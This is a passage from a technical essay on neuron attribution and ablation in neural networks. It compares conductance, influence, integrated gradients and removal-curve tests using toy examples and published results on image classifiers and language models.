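Neurons can therefore be treated as features for attribution, provided that the layers below the cut determine the path and the baseline. The baseline has to be h(x′), the neurons' activations at the baseline input x′, which need not be zero. For example, the neuron max(0, x + 1) is 1 when x is 0 and 3 when x is 2. If the output is just this neuron and the baseline input is x = 0, the neuron's attribution at x = 2 is 2. It would be 3 if the neuron's baseline were set to zero instead.

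The proof also means that conductance takes much less computation. Dhamdhere and colleagues needed several extra gradient operations for the original formula, which scaled so poorly that they limited one test to 100 images. A naive calculation needs a backward pass for each hidden neuron at every step, as Melander and colleagues note for a similar decomposition. The new form needs only one backward pass per step for the whole layer. For each neuron, one multiplies its slope at each step by the change in its activation since the previous step, then adds up the products across all steps.

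Dhamdhere and colleagues (2019) describe this shortcut as treating the activations as inputs to the later network. That description fits the straight path at the cut equally well, but their Theorem 2 rules out the straight path and not the shortcut.

A path from below has its own drawback. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that a neuron's activation can rise and fall again along the way. In a network with one input x, two neurons y₁ = 4x(1 − x) and y₂ = x, and the output y₁ × y₂, y₁ rises from 0 to 1 and returns to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. The output is 0 at both ends. The conductance is still −2/3 for y₁ and +2/3 for y₂, whereas a straight path at the cut gives both neurons zero.

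Conductance can therefore give a nonzero score to a neuron that has the same value on the baseline and the picture, because the score also depends on what the neuron does on half-dark versions of the picture. Integrated gradients at the inputs always gives zero to an input that is the same in both. Someone who wants to know which neurons matter for the picture itself could reasonably prefer the two zeros.

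### The shortcut in language models

Like *Matryoshka attribution*, tools for language models often move the model's input and multiply each unit's average slope by its total change in activation. Arora and colleagues consider this a reasonable approximation to conductance if the activation changes at a fairly steady rate. They call conductance arguably the most principled version, but note that recent benchmarks don't use it.

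Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, construct a case where the approximation ranks two units in the wrong order. The output is the sum of two branches, each with one unit. The first unit moves from 0 to 5/3, but most of that change happens in the middle third of the path, where the change doesn't affect the output. The first unit's branch contributes 2/3, and the other branch contributes 1. The first unit's slope is 1 for two thirds of the path and 0 for the rest, so the approximation gives it 5/3 × 2/3 = 10/9, more than the second unit's 1. (The paper prints 10/3 and 3, both three times too large, but the order is the same.) Conductance gives the correct values, 2/3 and 1. Wu and colleagues prove that it always recovers the exact contributions when the output is a sum of separate branches.

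They also used both methods to find circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia models. These circuits consisted of connections between components, not individual neurons. For each task, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts and compared the circuits found from each. Circuits found with conductance overlapped across samples at least as much as those found with the shortcut, and often more, but they didn't consistently reproduce the model's behaviour any better. Wu and colleagues suggest one reason is that the test holds the excluded connections fixed, so the activations no longer follow the path the method used for scoring.

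*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of such methods, compares the shortcut, which moves the model's input, with a method that blends the activations directly. In the Llama 3.1 results, which Arora and colleagues reproduce, the shortcut scores 0.10 on average and blending the activations scores 0.16, where 0 is perfect. Nearly all of the gap comes from two sets of school science questions, and the two methods are within 0.01 of each other on the other three tasks. A method that uses a single gradient and no path scores 0.08, better than either. These results give little reason to think that the choice of path decides how well these methods work in practice, though they may not carry over to neurons, because the scored components are whole attention heads and MLPs.

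### The dispute over signs

Dhamdhere and colleagues also object that internal influence can have the wrong sign. In the last section's example, a neuron computes −x and passes it straight to the output, so h(x) = −x and g(y) = y. As x goes from 0 to 1, the neuron's activation and the output both go from 0 to −1. The neuron's conductance is therefore 1 × (−1) = −1, but its internal influence is +1. The neuron is the only one in its layer, and they find it "highly undesirable" that its influence has the opposite sign to the output. They report that incorrect signs also occur in real networks, such as their sentiment classifier.

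This complaint applies to input features as well as neurons, and it doesn't depend on the path. A straight path at the cut also gives −1, as long as it starts from the baseline's activation. If the output is the brightness of a pixel, and the pixel goes from white in the baseline to black in the picture, the pixel's influence is positive and its integrated gradient is negative. The signs can differ whenever a number falls on the way from the baseline. With a black baseline, a pixel's brightness can't fall, but a neuron that is active on the black picture can be less active on the real one. A ReLU activation can't fall if its baseline is zero.

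The paper's example against gradient times activation also doesn't depend on the layers below the cut. Let the output be max(y − 1, 0), with y = 1.1. Gradient times activation is then 1.1, but the output is 0.1. (The paper puts the input just below 1, where the slope is zero, but the example only works just above 1.) Integrating the gradient along any path from zero gives the correct 0.1, with or without the lower layers. Of the paper's objections to rival measures, only Theorem 2 depends on those layers.

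Leino and colleagues reply that influence and attribution answer different questions. In the example, raising the neuron's activation slightly raises the output, so +1 is correct as a measure of sensitivity, while −1 is correct as the neuron's share of the change in output. The criticism holds only if influence must satisfy completeness, and they see no reason to require that. They suspect that the two kinds of measure have complementary uses, but leave the question of which measure suits which use to future work.

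The reply seems right to me as far as the definitions go. Someone who plans to adjust a neuron needs to know which way the output will move, and influence provides that. But sorting neurons by influence and reading the list as a breakdown of the score can mislead people, because a neuron near the top may have lowered the score for the picture being explained, compared with the baseline.

### Activations that no input produces

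Activations, unlike pixels, depend on one another, which is also a problem for both kinds of measure. Suppose a₂ = a₁² for every input and both neurons are at 1. Raising a₁ to 2 while a₂ stays at 1 gives the state (2, 1), which no input produces, because a₂ is 4 whenever a₁ is 2.

Unreachable states are common in wide layers. The standard version of VGG16 turns about 150,000 pixel values into about 3.2 million activations in its first layer, so its inputs can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of activations.

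A straight path at the cut can pass through states that no input produces. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1) it passes through (0.5, 0.5), whereas the lower layers would give (0.5, 0.25). The path used for conductance contains only states that some input produces. In the example for Theorem 2, every point on the straight path is reachable, so that objection doesn't depend on unreachable states.

Conductance still has this problem, because each slope along the path depends on unreachable states next to the reachable one. If the output is a₁ + a₂ and the path follows the reachable curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1), each neuron has a conductance of 1. Adding the term 10 × (a₂ − a₁²) to the upper network changes the conductance of a₁ to −9 and that of a₂ to 11, while the total stays at 2. Yet this term, like the extra term in the rug prices, is zero for every input.

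Whether this is a fault depends on what the explanation is for. The two upper networks process their activations differently, and anyone who edits a single neuron will see the difference. But for someone who only feeds the network pictures, −9 and 11 don't correspond to anything that could happen.

Leino and colleagues criticise integrated gradients because its axioms don't restrict it to inputs like the network's data. The same criticism applies to conductance. Every state on its path comes from some input, but most of those inputs are dimmed photographs, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

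Researchers who replace activations can avoid some impossible values by copying a neuron's activation from another real input. Mueller and colleagues cite several studies in favour of this approach, on the grounds that it only sets components to values they would actually take. But copying guarantees only that each value is possible, not that the combination is. If a₁ = 2 comes from one input and a₂ = 1 from another, the result is again the unreachable state (2, 1). Staying among reachable states requires changing a₁ and a₂ together, and then the effect can't be credited to either neuron alone.

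## What turning off a neuron measures

To ablate a neuron, one runs the network on an input, replaces the neuron's activation with some other value r, and lets the layers above the cut finish the calculation. The ablation effect is the resulting fall in the output:

Aⱼ(x) = g(z) − g(z with zⱼ set to r), where z = h(x)

The effect is positive if the neuron was raising the score and negative if it was lowering it. Influence describes a tiny change to the neuron, while ablation usually makes a large one. Attribution divides a fixed total among all the neurons of a layer, but each ablation effect comes from a separate experiment, so the effects needn't add up to any total. An advantage of ablation is that the network actually computes both scores in the subtraction. Multiplying the neuron's slope by zⱼ − r gives only an estimate of the effect, but researchers often settle for it because one backward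 pass provides it for every neuron at once.

### The replacement value

Suppose a neuron feeds straight into a logit with a weight of 1, and its activation on the photograph under study is 2.6. Its ablation effect is then 2.6 minus the replacement value:

| Replacement | Value | Effect | What the effect measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2.6 | Everything the neuron passes on |
| Average over many inputs | 2.5 | 0.1 | How far this photograph moves the neuron from its usual level |
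| Activation on a black image | 1.0 | 1.6 | The neuron's part in the change from black image to photograph |
| Activation on another photograph | 2.4 | 0.2 | What depends on the difference between the two photographs |

All of these effects are valid. The black-image value is the natural choice for comparison with attributions, because setting the whole layer to its activations on the baseline input changes the output to F(x′). Resample ablation takes the value from another input, and its result depends on the input chosen. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero in its main experiments but notes that zero is an arbitrary value to the model and that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral.

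Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found real neurons that behave like the one in the table. A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's logit lead over the wrong one by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their averages, or with their values from other capital questions, also had almost no effect. These activations were typically about 2.5 in magnitude and varied by only about 0.1 between questions. The right answer's lead depends on this nearly constant signal, but there is no evidence that the signal carries information specific to Paris. The same neuron had the largest single effect on all ten questions, so a neuron can rank first for every instance without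 carrying information that distinguishes them.

Copying activations from a well-chosen second input can test something more specific. Yavuz asked Qwen3-1.7B who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, and its answer was "Scar". When Yavuz copied in the activations of 12 neurons from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", the answer changed to "Simba". Across 11 questions of this type, copying from the matching simpler question typically cut the right answer's lead by 152 per cent, so the other answer overtook it. Copying from an unrelated question still cut the lead by 85 per cent, so much of the effect was general disruption.

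Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate these two kinds of damage. Replacing an activation deletes the information it carried about the input. It may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The later layers may then respond as if the input were a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To minimise spoofing, they search for the constant value that does the least damage on average. In GPT-2 small, on a task of completing sentences with the right name, this constant typically did only 11 per cent as much damage as zero, 18 per cent as much as resampling and 33 per cent as much as the average. The extra damage from those three replacements must be spoofing, since none of the four contains any information about the input. The components were attention heads and whole MLPs, so the percentages may be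 different for neurons.

### Removal curves

A single ablation tests one neuron, but researchers usually want to test a whole ranking. The standard test began with pixels. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, ranked the regions of an image by importance and destroyed them one after another, starting with the most important. They overwrote each region, a square of nine by nine pixels, with random values and recorded the class score after each step. A good ranking should make the score fall early. Their summary number is the average fall over all steps, including step 0:

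AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k from 0 to L

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k regions are removed, and the result is averaged over many images. If removing three regions one at a time takes the score from 10 to 6, 5 and 5, the falls from the original score are 0, 4, 5 and 5, which average 3.5. Removing the same regions in the opposite order might give scores of 10, 9 and 5, and the average fall would be only 1.5.

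Samek and colleagues removed 100 regions, about 16 per cent of the image, from each of 5,040 images in each of three collections, and used removal in random order as the control. On one collection, ranking regions by the size of the gradient did worse than the random order. They point out that the gradient measures sensitivity and was never meant for this test. The same mismatch arises when a removal curve ranks neurons by influence.

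Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, object that a photograph with a tenth of its pixels painted over is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall for that reason alone. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 77 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but a new ResNet-50 trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 64 per cent. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

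ROAR ("remove and retrain") deletes the pixels ranked most important from every training and test image, trains new networks on the altered images and measures their accuracy. By this test, plain gradients and integrated gradients were no better than random rankings.

After retraining, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the network being tested is no longer the one the ranking was meant to explain. Their artificial example shows why this matters. Only four of its 16 features carry information about the answer, but all 16 share a large common noise. Deleting the other 12 quickly ruins the original linear model's accuracy, while a retrained model loses none. They count this as a success for retraining, but a linear model can use those 12 features to estimate the noise and subtract it, so the original model probably did depend on them. ROAR measures which features a model needs to learn the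 task, while the plain removal curve measures which features this model uses, along with its reaction to strange inputs.

ROAR scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to the network. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred the importance maps before deleting pixels. Blurring can't add information about the network, but the scores improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring makes the deleted pixels clump together, which makes them harder to fill in from their surroundings. On photographs of birds, retrained networks reached 62 per cent accuracy when a random 90 per cent of the pixels were deleted, but only 5 per cent when one random rectangle of the same area was deleted.

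### Whether the objection is weaker for neurons

In some respects, turning off a neuron disrupts a network less than painting over pixels does. A ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever its pattern is absent, so the layers above have received that value many times. Some networks are also trained with neurons turned off. In VGG16, for example, dropout turned off a random half of the neurons in the fully connected layers at each training step. Turning off one neuron also changes only a small part of a layer with thousands.

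But neurons constrain one another more tightly than pixels do, so values copied from other inputs can still form a combination that no input produces. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that enough copying always produces such combinations, unless the natural activations fill a box whose sides line up with the neurons. They add that activations no input produces are harmless if later layers don't respond to the difference, but can also trigger computations that never run on real inputs.

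The harm grows with the number of neurons replaced. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) replaced a random half of the attention neurons (numbers inside the attention heads, not MLP neurons) in Mistral 7B, a language model. Setting each of these neurons to a fixed value (zero, its average or its most common value) lowered the model's accuracy at predicting the next token from 60 per cent to about 50 per cent. Replacing them with activations from random text lowered it to between 18 and 27 per cent. Neither kind of replacement contains information about the real text, so the extra drop in accuracy comes from what the random activations inserted.

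A network retrained with one neuron fixed at zero would develop different neurons. Its accuracy would therefore show whether the design can do without one neuron, not what that neuron did in the original network.

The objection that ablation puts the network in an unusual state matters more for some claims than for others. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, note that ablation shifts activations away from their usual range rather than removing a component, and they aim to predict how that shift changes the output. If a logit falls by 3 when a neuron is set to zero, that drop is a fact about the network, however unusual the resulting state. To say that the neuron supplied 3 of the logit is an interpretation, and the objection applies to it in full. The two statements are often close when a single ReLU neuron is set to zero,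 but there is little reason to expect this when half a layer is.

### Three pairs of neurons

Even if every single effect is exact, the effects may not predict what happens when several neurons go off together. Take two neurons, each with an activation of 1, and let "off" mean 0:

| | Redundant | Joint | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | min(a₁ + a₂, 1) | a₁ × a₂ | a₁ − a₂ |
| Output with both on | 1 | 1 | 0 |
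| Gradients for a₁ and a₂ | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and −1 |
| Effect of turning off a₁ alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of turning off a₂ alone | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum of the single effects | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Effect of turning off both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the redundant pair, which is the capped sum from earlier, either neuron can produce the full output alone, so turning off just one has no effect. In the joint pair, the output needs both neurons, so turning off either one removes all of it, and adding the two effects counts the same output twice. In the opposed pair, the neurons cancel out, so turning off both changes nothing, and the effects of turning off each one alone correctly add up to zero.

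The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects, which is +1 for the redundant pair, −1 for the joint pair and 0 for the opposed pair. It is zero whenever the output is a function of a₁ plus a function of a₂, as it is for a logit at the last hidden layer. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that, for any set of neurons, the effect of ablating the set is the sum of the single effects plus an interaction term for every pair, triple and larger group, which makes 4,083 interaction terms for a set of 12 neurons.

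The gradients here happen to equal the effects of turning off single neurons, but the two can differ. With the cap at 1.5 instead of 1, the redundant pair still has gradients of zero, but turning off one neuron lowers the output from 1.5 to 1.

Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) assign one half to every neuron in both the redundant pair and the joint pair, so they don't distinguish the two pairs. Ablation does, because turning off a single neuron changes the output for the joint pair but not for the redundant pair.

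One can also start with both neurons off and turn one on. This raises the output by 1 in the redundant pair and by 0 in the joint pair, the reverse of the ablation effects. A component can therefore be necessary for an output without being able to produce it alone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the attention heads of language models by swapping activations between paired prompts. When the prompts in a pair differed by a single word, the two tests ranked the heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. For less similar prompts in GPT-2 medium, the correlation was 0.15.

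Real networks contain groups of redundant components. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports six MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that favour words starting with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them does almost no damage, but removing all six changed the probability of the model's top word by 0.42 on average, compared with an average starting probability of 0.57. Attention heads can behave in the same way. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that turning off 11 related heads together in GPT-2 small lowered the answer's lead by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 obtained by adding up their single effects. For a random set of 11 heads, the combined effect was roughly equal to the sum of the single effects.

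Yavuz measured the effect of turning off each of the 4,096 subsets of every group of 12 neurons. On the capital questions, a subset's effect was almost exactly the sum of its neurons' individual effects. On the Lion King type of question, it was typically about 80 per cent of that sum, which is a mild version of the joint pair. Redundancy was also common. In Llama-3.2-1B, turning off the full group changed the answer on ten questions, and on seven of them, turning off either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to change it.

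Removal curves have the same problems. In the redundant pair, whichever neuron is removed first appears useless, and the other appears responsible for the whole effect. In the joint pair, the first neuron removed appears responsible for the whole effect, and the second appears useless. A steep curve therefore supports the ranking as a whole, but the drop at any one step doesn't measure the importance of the neuron removed at that step.

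### Predicting joint ablations

A score for each neuron would be more useful if adding up the scores predicted what happens when several neurons go off. Shrikumar and colleagues tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. For each image they took the 10 per cent of neurons in a layer whose activations differed most from their values on a black image, and reset them to those values. They compared the change in the output with the sum of the neurons' scores. (The output was the top class's logit minus the average logit.)

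Completeness guarantees a perfect prediction when the whole layer is reset, but not for a tenth of it. These were the average errors:

| Scoring method | First convolutional layer | Second convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 458 | 256 |
| Gradient times change in activation | 457 | 255 |
| DeepLIFT, simple rule throughout | 454 | 255 |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422 | 146 |

DeepLIFT, an older method, passes differences from the baseline back through the network layer by layer. Its default settings add a rule for some of the cases that integrated gradients handle badly, and that rule accounts for nearly all of the difference in results. Raising the number of steps for conductance from 10 to 100 didn't help, so numerical imprecision doesn't explain the error. For this task, averaging along a path gave no advantage over a single gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against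 generalising from this result, because a single gradient is prone to saturation.

The test compares methods, but the errors alone don't show how good the best one is. It also concerns sums over many neurons, where an overestimate for one can offset an underestimate for another, so a method could do well on the test and still misjudge each neuron.

Shah and colleagues turn the problem around and choose the scores that predict joint ablations best. They call the general task component modelling: given any set of components to ablate, predict the output. Their method, COAR, uses the simplest kind of predictor, a constant plus one fixed number for each component that stays on. For a single image, it works as follows:

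1. Ablate a random 5 or 10 per cent of the network's components and record the output, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit.
2. Repeat this with different random sets, between 50,000 and 200,000 times depending on the network.
3. Fit a linear regression to the results. Each component's coefficient is its score.

The components were convolutional filters in two ResNets, and rows of weight matrices in a vision transformer, an image classifier built like a language model. Shah and colleagues then checked the predictions against new random sets of the same size. These are the average correlations between predicted and actual outputs:

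| Scores | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| COAR | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Single ablation effects | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Gradient times change in weights | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Conductance | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Internal influence | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

A linear predictor's success is surprising, given how many interactions a deep network could have. Adding up scores can predict reasonably well, provided the scores come from ablating many components at once. The effects of ablating one component at a time predict noticeably worse, although each is exact for the intact network. The scores also helped select eight of ResNet-50's 22,720 filters whose ablation cut its accuracy on chain-link fences from 66 to 20 per cent and left its overall accuracy intact.

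A COAR score, however, is an average over networks with some neurons turned off. If each neuron in the redundant pair is off a tenth of the time, the regression gives each a score of 0.1, because turning one off matters only when the other is already off. Each neuron in the joint pair gets 0.9, because turning one off matters only when the other is still on. In the intact network, turning off one neuron has an effect of 0 in the redundant pair and 1 in the joint pair. If half the neurons were off at a time, each neuron in both pairs would get 0.5, so the score depends on how many neurons the experimenter turns off at a time.

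The near-zero results for conductance and influence come from a test that wasn't designed for what they measure. Shah and colleagues set a filter's weights to zero, which isn't the same as returning its activations to a baseline. In a ResNet, a normalisation step follows each filter, so a filter whose weights are zero still passes on a constant. The team also ablated filters from every layer at once, whereas conductance divides up the full output separately at each layer. The results show that neither measure can replace this kind of ablation, but they don't show that either is a bad measure of slope or share.

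### Compensation by later layers

In a deep network, ablating a neuron changes the input to later layers, and their response may hide part of the damage. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separate a component's direct effect from its total effect. The direct effect is what the component itself adds to the logit while everything else stays fixed. The total effect, which an ordinary ablation measures, also includes the response of later layers.

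Their toy example is an output y = x + f, where f is a backup that equals 0 when x has its normal value, say 5, and equals 5 when x has any other value. In the intact network, all of y comes from x. Setting x to zero raises the backup to 5, so y is still 5 and the ablation effect is zero. The redundant pair also gives an effect of zero, but both of its neurons are active before the ablation, whereas the backup becomes active only after it.

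McGrath and colleagues looked for this behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport an athlete plays. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and measured how each later layer's direct effect changed. When they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit, so ablating a layer that directly contributed 10 units would lower the logit by only about 3.

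Some of this repair happens without backup components taking over. Before computing the logits, a language model divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's overall size. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that ablating an attention head tends to reduce that size, so the division amplifies what remains.

A small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component did little in the intact network, because other components may have compensated for its loss. McGrath and colleagues suggest that such compensation is more likely for important components. But they ablated whole layers, and their experiment doesn't show that a network would compensate for the loss of one neuron among thousands. The compensation they found was also incomplete, so on average a component with a large direct effect still had some total effect.

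### Effects too small to measure

Single neurons may also have effects too small to detect. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, studied small language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The neuron experiments cover one model family. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which has 250,880 MLP neurons, Mishra ablated groups of different sizes and measured how much worse the model predicted the tokens of its own reasoning on school maths problems.

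For a single neuron, the typical change in the loss was 0.000024. A sham change no bigger than a rounding error already moved the loss by about 0.0001, so most single effects were below the measurement floor. Mishra also split the problems into two halves, ranked the groups separately on each half and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean none:

| Neurons in each group | Agreement between halves |
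|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

For this model and this measure, a ranking of single neurons is almost entirely noise. We can infer little from this about the very top of the ranking, because a rank correlation weights every neuron equally and most neurons hardly matter for most tokens. Averaging the loss over long stretches of reasoning also dilutes the effect of any neuron that is decisive for only a few words. The six "an" neurons of Shilov and colleagues might well look like noise on a test like this, although they have a large joint effect after the right word.

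Mishra then took 50 groups of 100 neurons and compared each group's effect with the sum of its members' single effects. The group effect and the sum had opposite signs in 90 per cent of the groups, and the group effect was typically a tenth the size of the sum. Mishra concludes that the neurons' effects cancel, but cancellation alone can't produce opposite signs, which require either interactions between neurons or errors in the single effects. In the opposed pair, for example, the single effects cancel completely and still add up to the pair's joint effect.

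Errors in the single-neuron effects are a serious possibility. Purely random errors would have made the sum positive in about half of the 50 groups, but it was negative in all of them. However, a consistent error of just 0.00001 per neuron, far below the measurement floor, would add up to 0.001 over 100 neurons. Mishra also scored single neurons with a gradient-based estimate, whose rankings had a correlation of 0.65 with those from true ablations, too low to pass the study's own check. The finding is good evidence against adding up single effects of this size. It is still unclear whether the neurons really interact so strongly, and testing this would require single effects large enough to measure.

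## Whether the most important neuron for a class is important for each instance

A class ranking orders neurons by their average importance over the pictures of a class, and an instance ranking orders them by their importance for one picture. If the two agree, a single list of neurons can explain thousands of predictions. But people can mean three different things when they say that the rankings agree:

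- Same winner: the neuron at the top of the class ranking is also at the top of every instance ranking.
- Similar order: the class ranking and the instance rankings put the neurons in roughly the same order.
- Equal damage: turning neurons off in class order lowers the score about as fast as turning them off in each picture's own order.

Any one of these can be true without the other two, and most of the published evidence bears on only one of them.

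### How an average can mislead

Suppose a class contains two kinds of picture in equal numbers, and two neurons contribute to the class score as follows:

| | First half of the pictures | Second half | Class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Neuron B | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

Neuron A ranks first for the class but contributes nothing to the score in half of the pictures. If the neurons' contributions add up, turning off A in every picture lowers the score by 3 on average. Turning off each picture's own top neuron lowers it by 6 in one half of the pictures and by 3 in the other, an average of 4.5. Turning off both neurons lowers it by 5.5 on average, regardless of the order. The removal curves for the two rankings therefore start and end at the same points and can differ only in between.

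An average can also miss a neuron that is important for only some instances. If A contributed 4 instead of 6, its average would be 2 and B would rank first for the class, although A would still be the top neuron for half of the pictures. *NeuCEPT* (2022) describes this problem and gives two examples from Inception-v3, an image classifier. The goldfish and bee classes each have a neuron that responds to one group of pictures but not to another, and the two groups look different. Neither neuron is among the most active for its class. This ranking used activation levels, though, so a better measure of importance might have found both neurons.

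Turning off the top neuron for a class can do about as much damage as turning off the top neuron for each picture, even if the two are often different neurons. Suppose neuron A contributes 3.2 to the class score on half of the pictures and 2.9 on the rest, while neuron B contributes 3 on all of them. A has the higher average, 3.05, but B is the top neuron for half of the pictures. Turning off A everywhere lowers the score by 3.05 on average, and turning off each picture's own top neuron lowers it by 3.1, a difference too small to notice on a removal curve.

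### Removing neurons in class order

Leino and colleagues ran the main test of equal damage on VGG16, using pictures from five randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They cut the network at the first fully connected layer. For each picture, they set the neurons to zero in decreasing order of influence and recorded the output for the predicted class. They scaled the output so that it averaged 1 for intact pictures and 0 for an input of all zeros.

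They ran the test with an "individual" ranking, based on the influences measured on the picture itself, and a "mean" ranking, based on the average influences over its class. For comparison, they did the same with pixels ranked by integrated gradients, which had done better than the other pixel methods they tried.

The gap between the individual and mean curves was very small for neurons but not for pixels. The output also fell faster when Leino and colleagues removed neurons than when they removed the same percentage of pixels. They conclude that the neurons relevant to a class on average also tend to contribute consistently across its instances.

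The curves support the claim that the damage is equal, but they don't show that the pictures share the same top neuron. Two pictures could have different top neurons and still produce almost the same curves, as in the example with 3.05 and 3.1.

Influence also does not account for activation. On any one photograph, some high-influence neurons are already at zero, so turning them off does nothing. The class ranking and the individual ranking can both include such neurons, which reduces the damage measured for each ranking by the same amount. The neurons that affect the output can therefore differ from photograph to photograph without producing a gap between the two rankings' curves.

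The individual ranking may also be a weak baseline. It uses the gradient at a single point, and Samek and colleagues found that gradient rankings of image regions could do worse than a random order. A better individual ranking might make the output fall faster than the class ranking does.

The class ranking worked nearly as well overall as the individual ranking, which is more impressive if the output was the softmax probability p, as it is elsewhere in the paper. In that case, the gradients shrink roughly in proportion to p(1 − p), so a picture with a probability of 0.5 counts about 25 times as much in the class average as one with 0.99. The class ranking would then come mostly from pictures the network was unsure about.

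The neurons were ranked by influence and the pixels by integrated gradients, so the comparison changes both the units and the ranking method. Ranking both by influence would have made the comparison cleaner, although the pixels would probably have done even worse.

### Comparing the rankings themselves

Selvaraju, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2018), in *Choose Your Neuron*, directly measured a similar consistency in which neurons matter for a class. They wanted to build classifiers for new kinds of animal by predicting from written descriptions which neurons should matter for each one. This only works if a class has a stable set of important neurons.

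Researchers trained VGG16 on photographs of 50 animal species and studied the 512 channels of its last convolutional layer. They measured each channel's importance by averaging the gradient of the class score over all positions in the channel. For 10,000 random images, the average rank correlation of channel importances was 0.817 between images of the same class and 0.076 between images of different classes.

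This is good evidence that the order is similar from picture to picture. The figure of 0.817 compares single pictures with one another, and a class average should match each picture more closely, because averaging cancels out much of what is peculiar to any one picture. For ordinary correlations over many pictures, the expected correlation between the average and a single picture is the square root of the correlation between pairs, which here would be about 0.90.

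A high rank correlation is much weaker evidence that two rankings have the same top channel than that they are similar overall. It gives every channel equal weight, and most of the 512 channels are far from the top. If two rankings are identical except that the top ten channels are in reverse order, their correlation is still above 0.9999.

The low correlation between classes could come entirely from a change of score, because when Selvaraju and colleagues compare a zebra with a whale, they change both the image and the score whose gradient they take. Their later observations suggest this explanation. They found that importances were only weakly correlated with image features, and they could compute importances for a new class from random ImageNet photographs, whatever the photographs showed. If the gradient of the zebra score is much the same on a zebra and on a teapot, the figure of 0.817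 mainly reflects the layers above the cut, and it could be high even if zebras had little in common.

### Using a class ranking on new pictures

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested whether the neurons ranked highest for a class are useful for recognising new pictures of that class. They chose four sets of five ImageNet classes. One set contained dog breeds, one contained kinds of water vessel, and two contained random classes. Each class had about 50 pictures, 30 for training and 20 for testing.

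For each class, they combined every channel's importance over the training pictures. They kept the few channels with the highest values for any of the five classes and trained a simple linear classifier on those channels alone. These are the average accuracies on the test pictures, in per cent, where guessing would give 20:

| Ranking | 5 channels | 10 channels | 20 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 68.9 | 81.6 | 87.8 |
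| Gradient times activation | 56.9 | 76.0 | 84.4 |
| Influence | 48.5 | 62.2 | 72.5 |
| Activation | 46.5 | 48.5 | 60.5 |

The results varied widely between sets. Five channels chosen by conductance gave 88 per cent on a random set (matchstick, meerkat, ruffed grouse, cheeseburger and toaster) but only 49 per cent on water vessels. Each set had at most 100 test pictures, so a difference of one or two percentage points is one or two pictures.

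For classes as different as meerkats and toasters, the leading channels probably respond to most pictures of the class. If the five channels were roughly one per class, and each responded to only half of its class, the classifier would have had little information about the other half and could hardly have scored 88 per cent. This applies only to very different classes, because five channels aren't enough to tell similar ones apart.

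However, the test measures how much information the channels carry about the class, and the new classifier can use them in ways that the original network didn't. A channel can also be important for every picture of a class without being specific to that class. Dhamdhere and colleagues found one channel that responds to glare and another that responds to red areas, and both had high conductance on pictures with different labels.

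Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a channel's effect is usually spread across many images. They set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured the change in accuracy and loss on every ImageNet validation image. On average, the 10 per cent of images that activated a channel most accounted for only 31 per cent of its total effect. This share was 39 per cent in the last group of layers and 12 per cent in the first layer, barely more than the 10 per cent an even spread would give.

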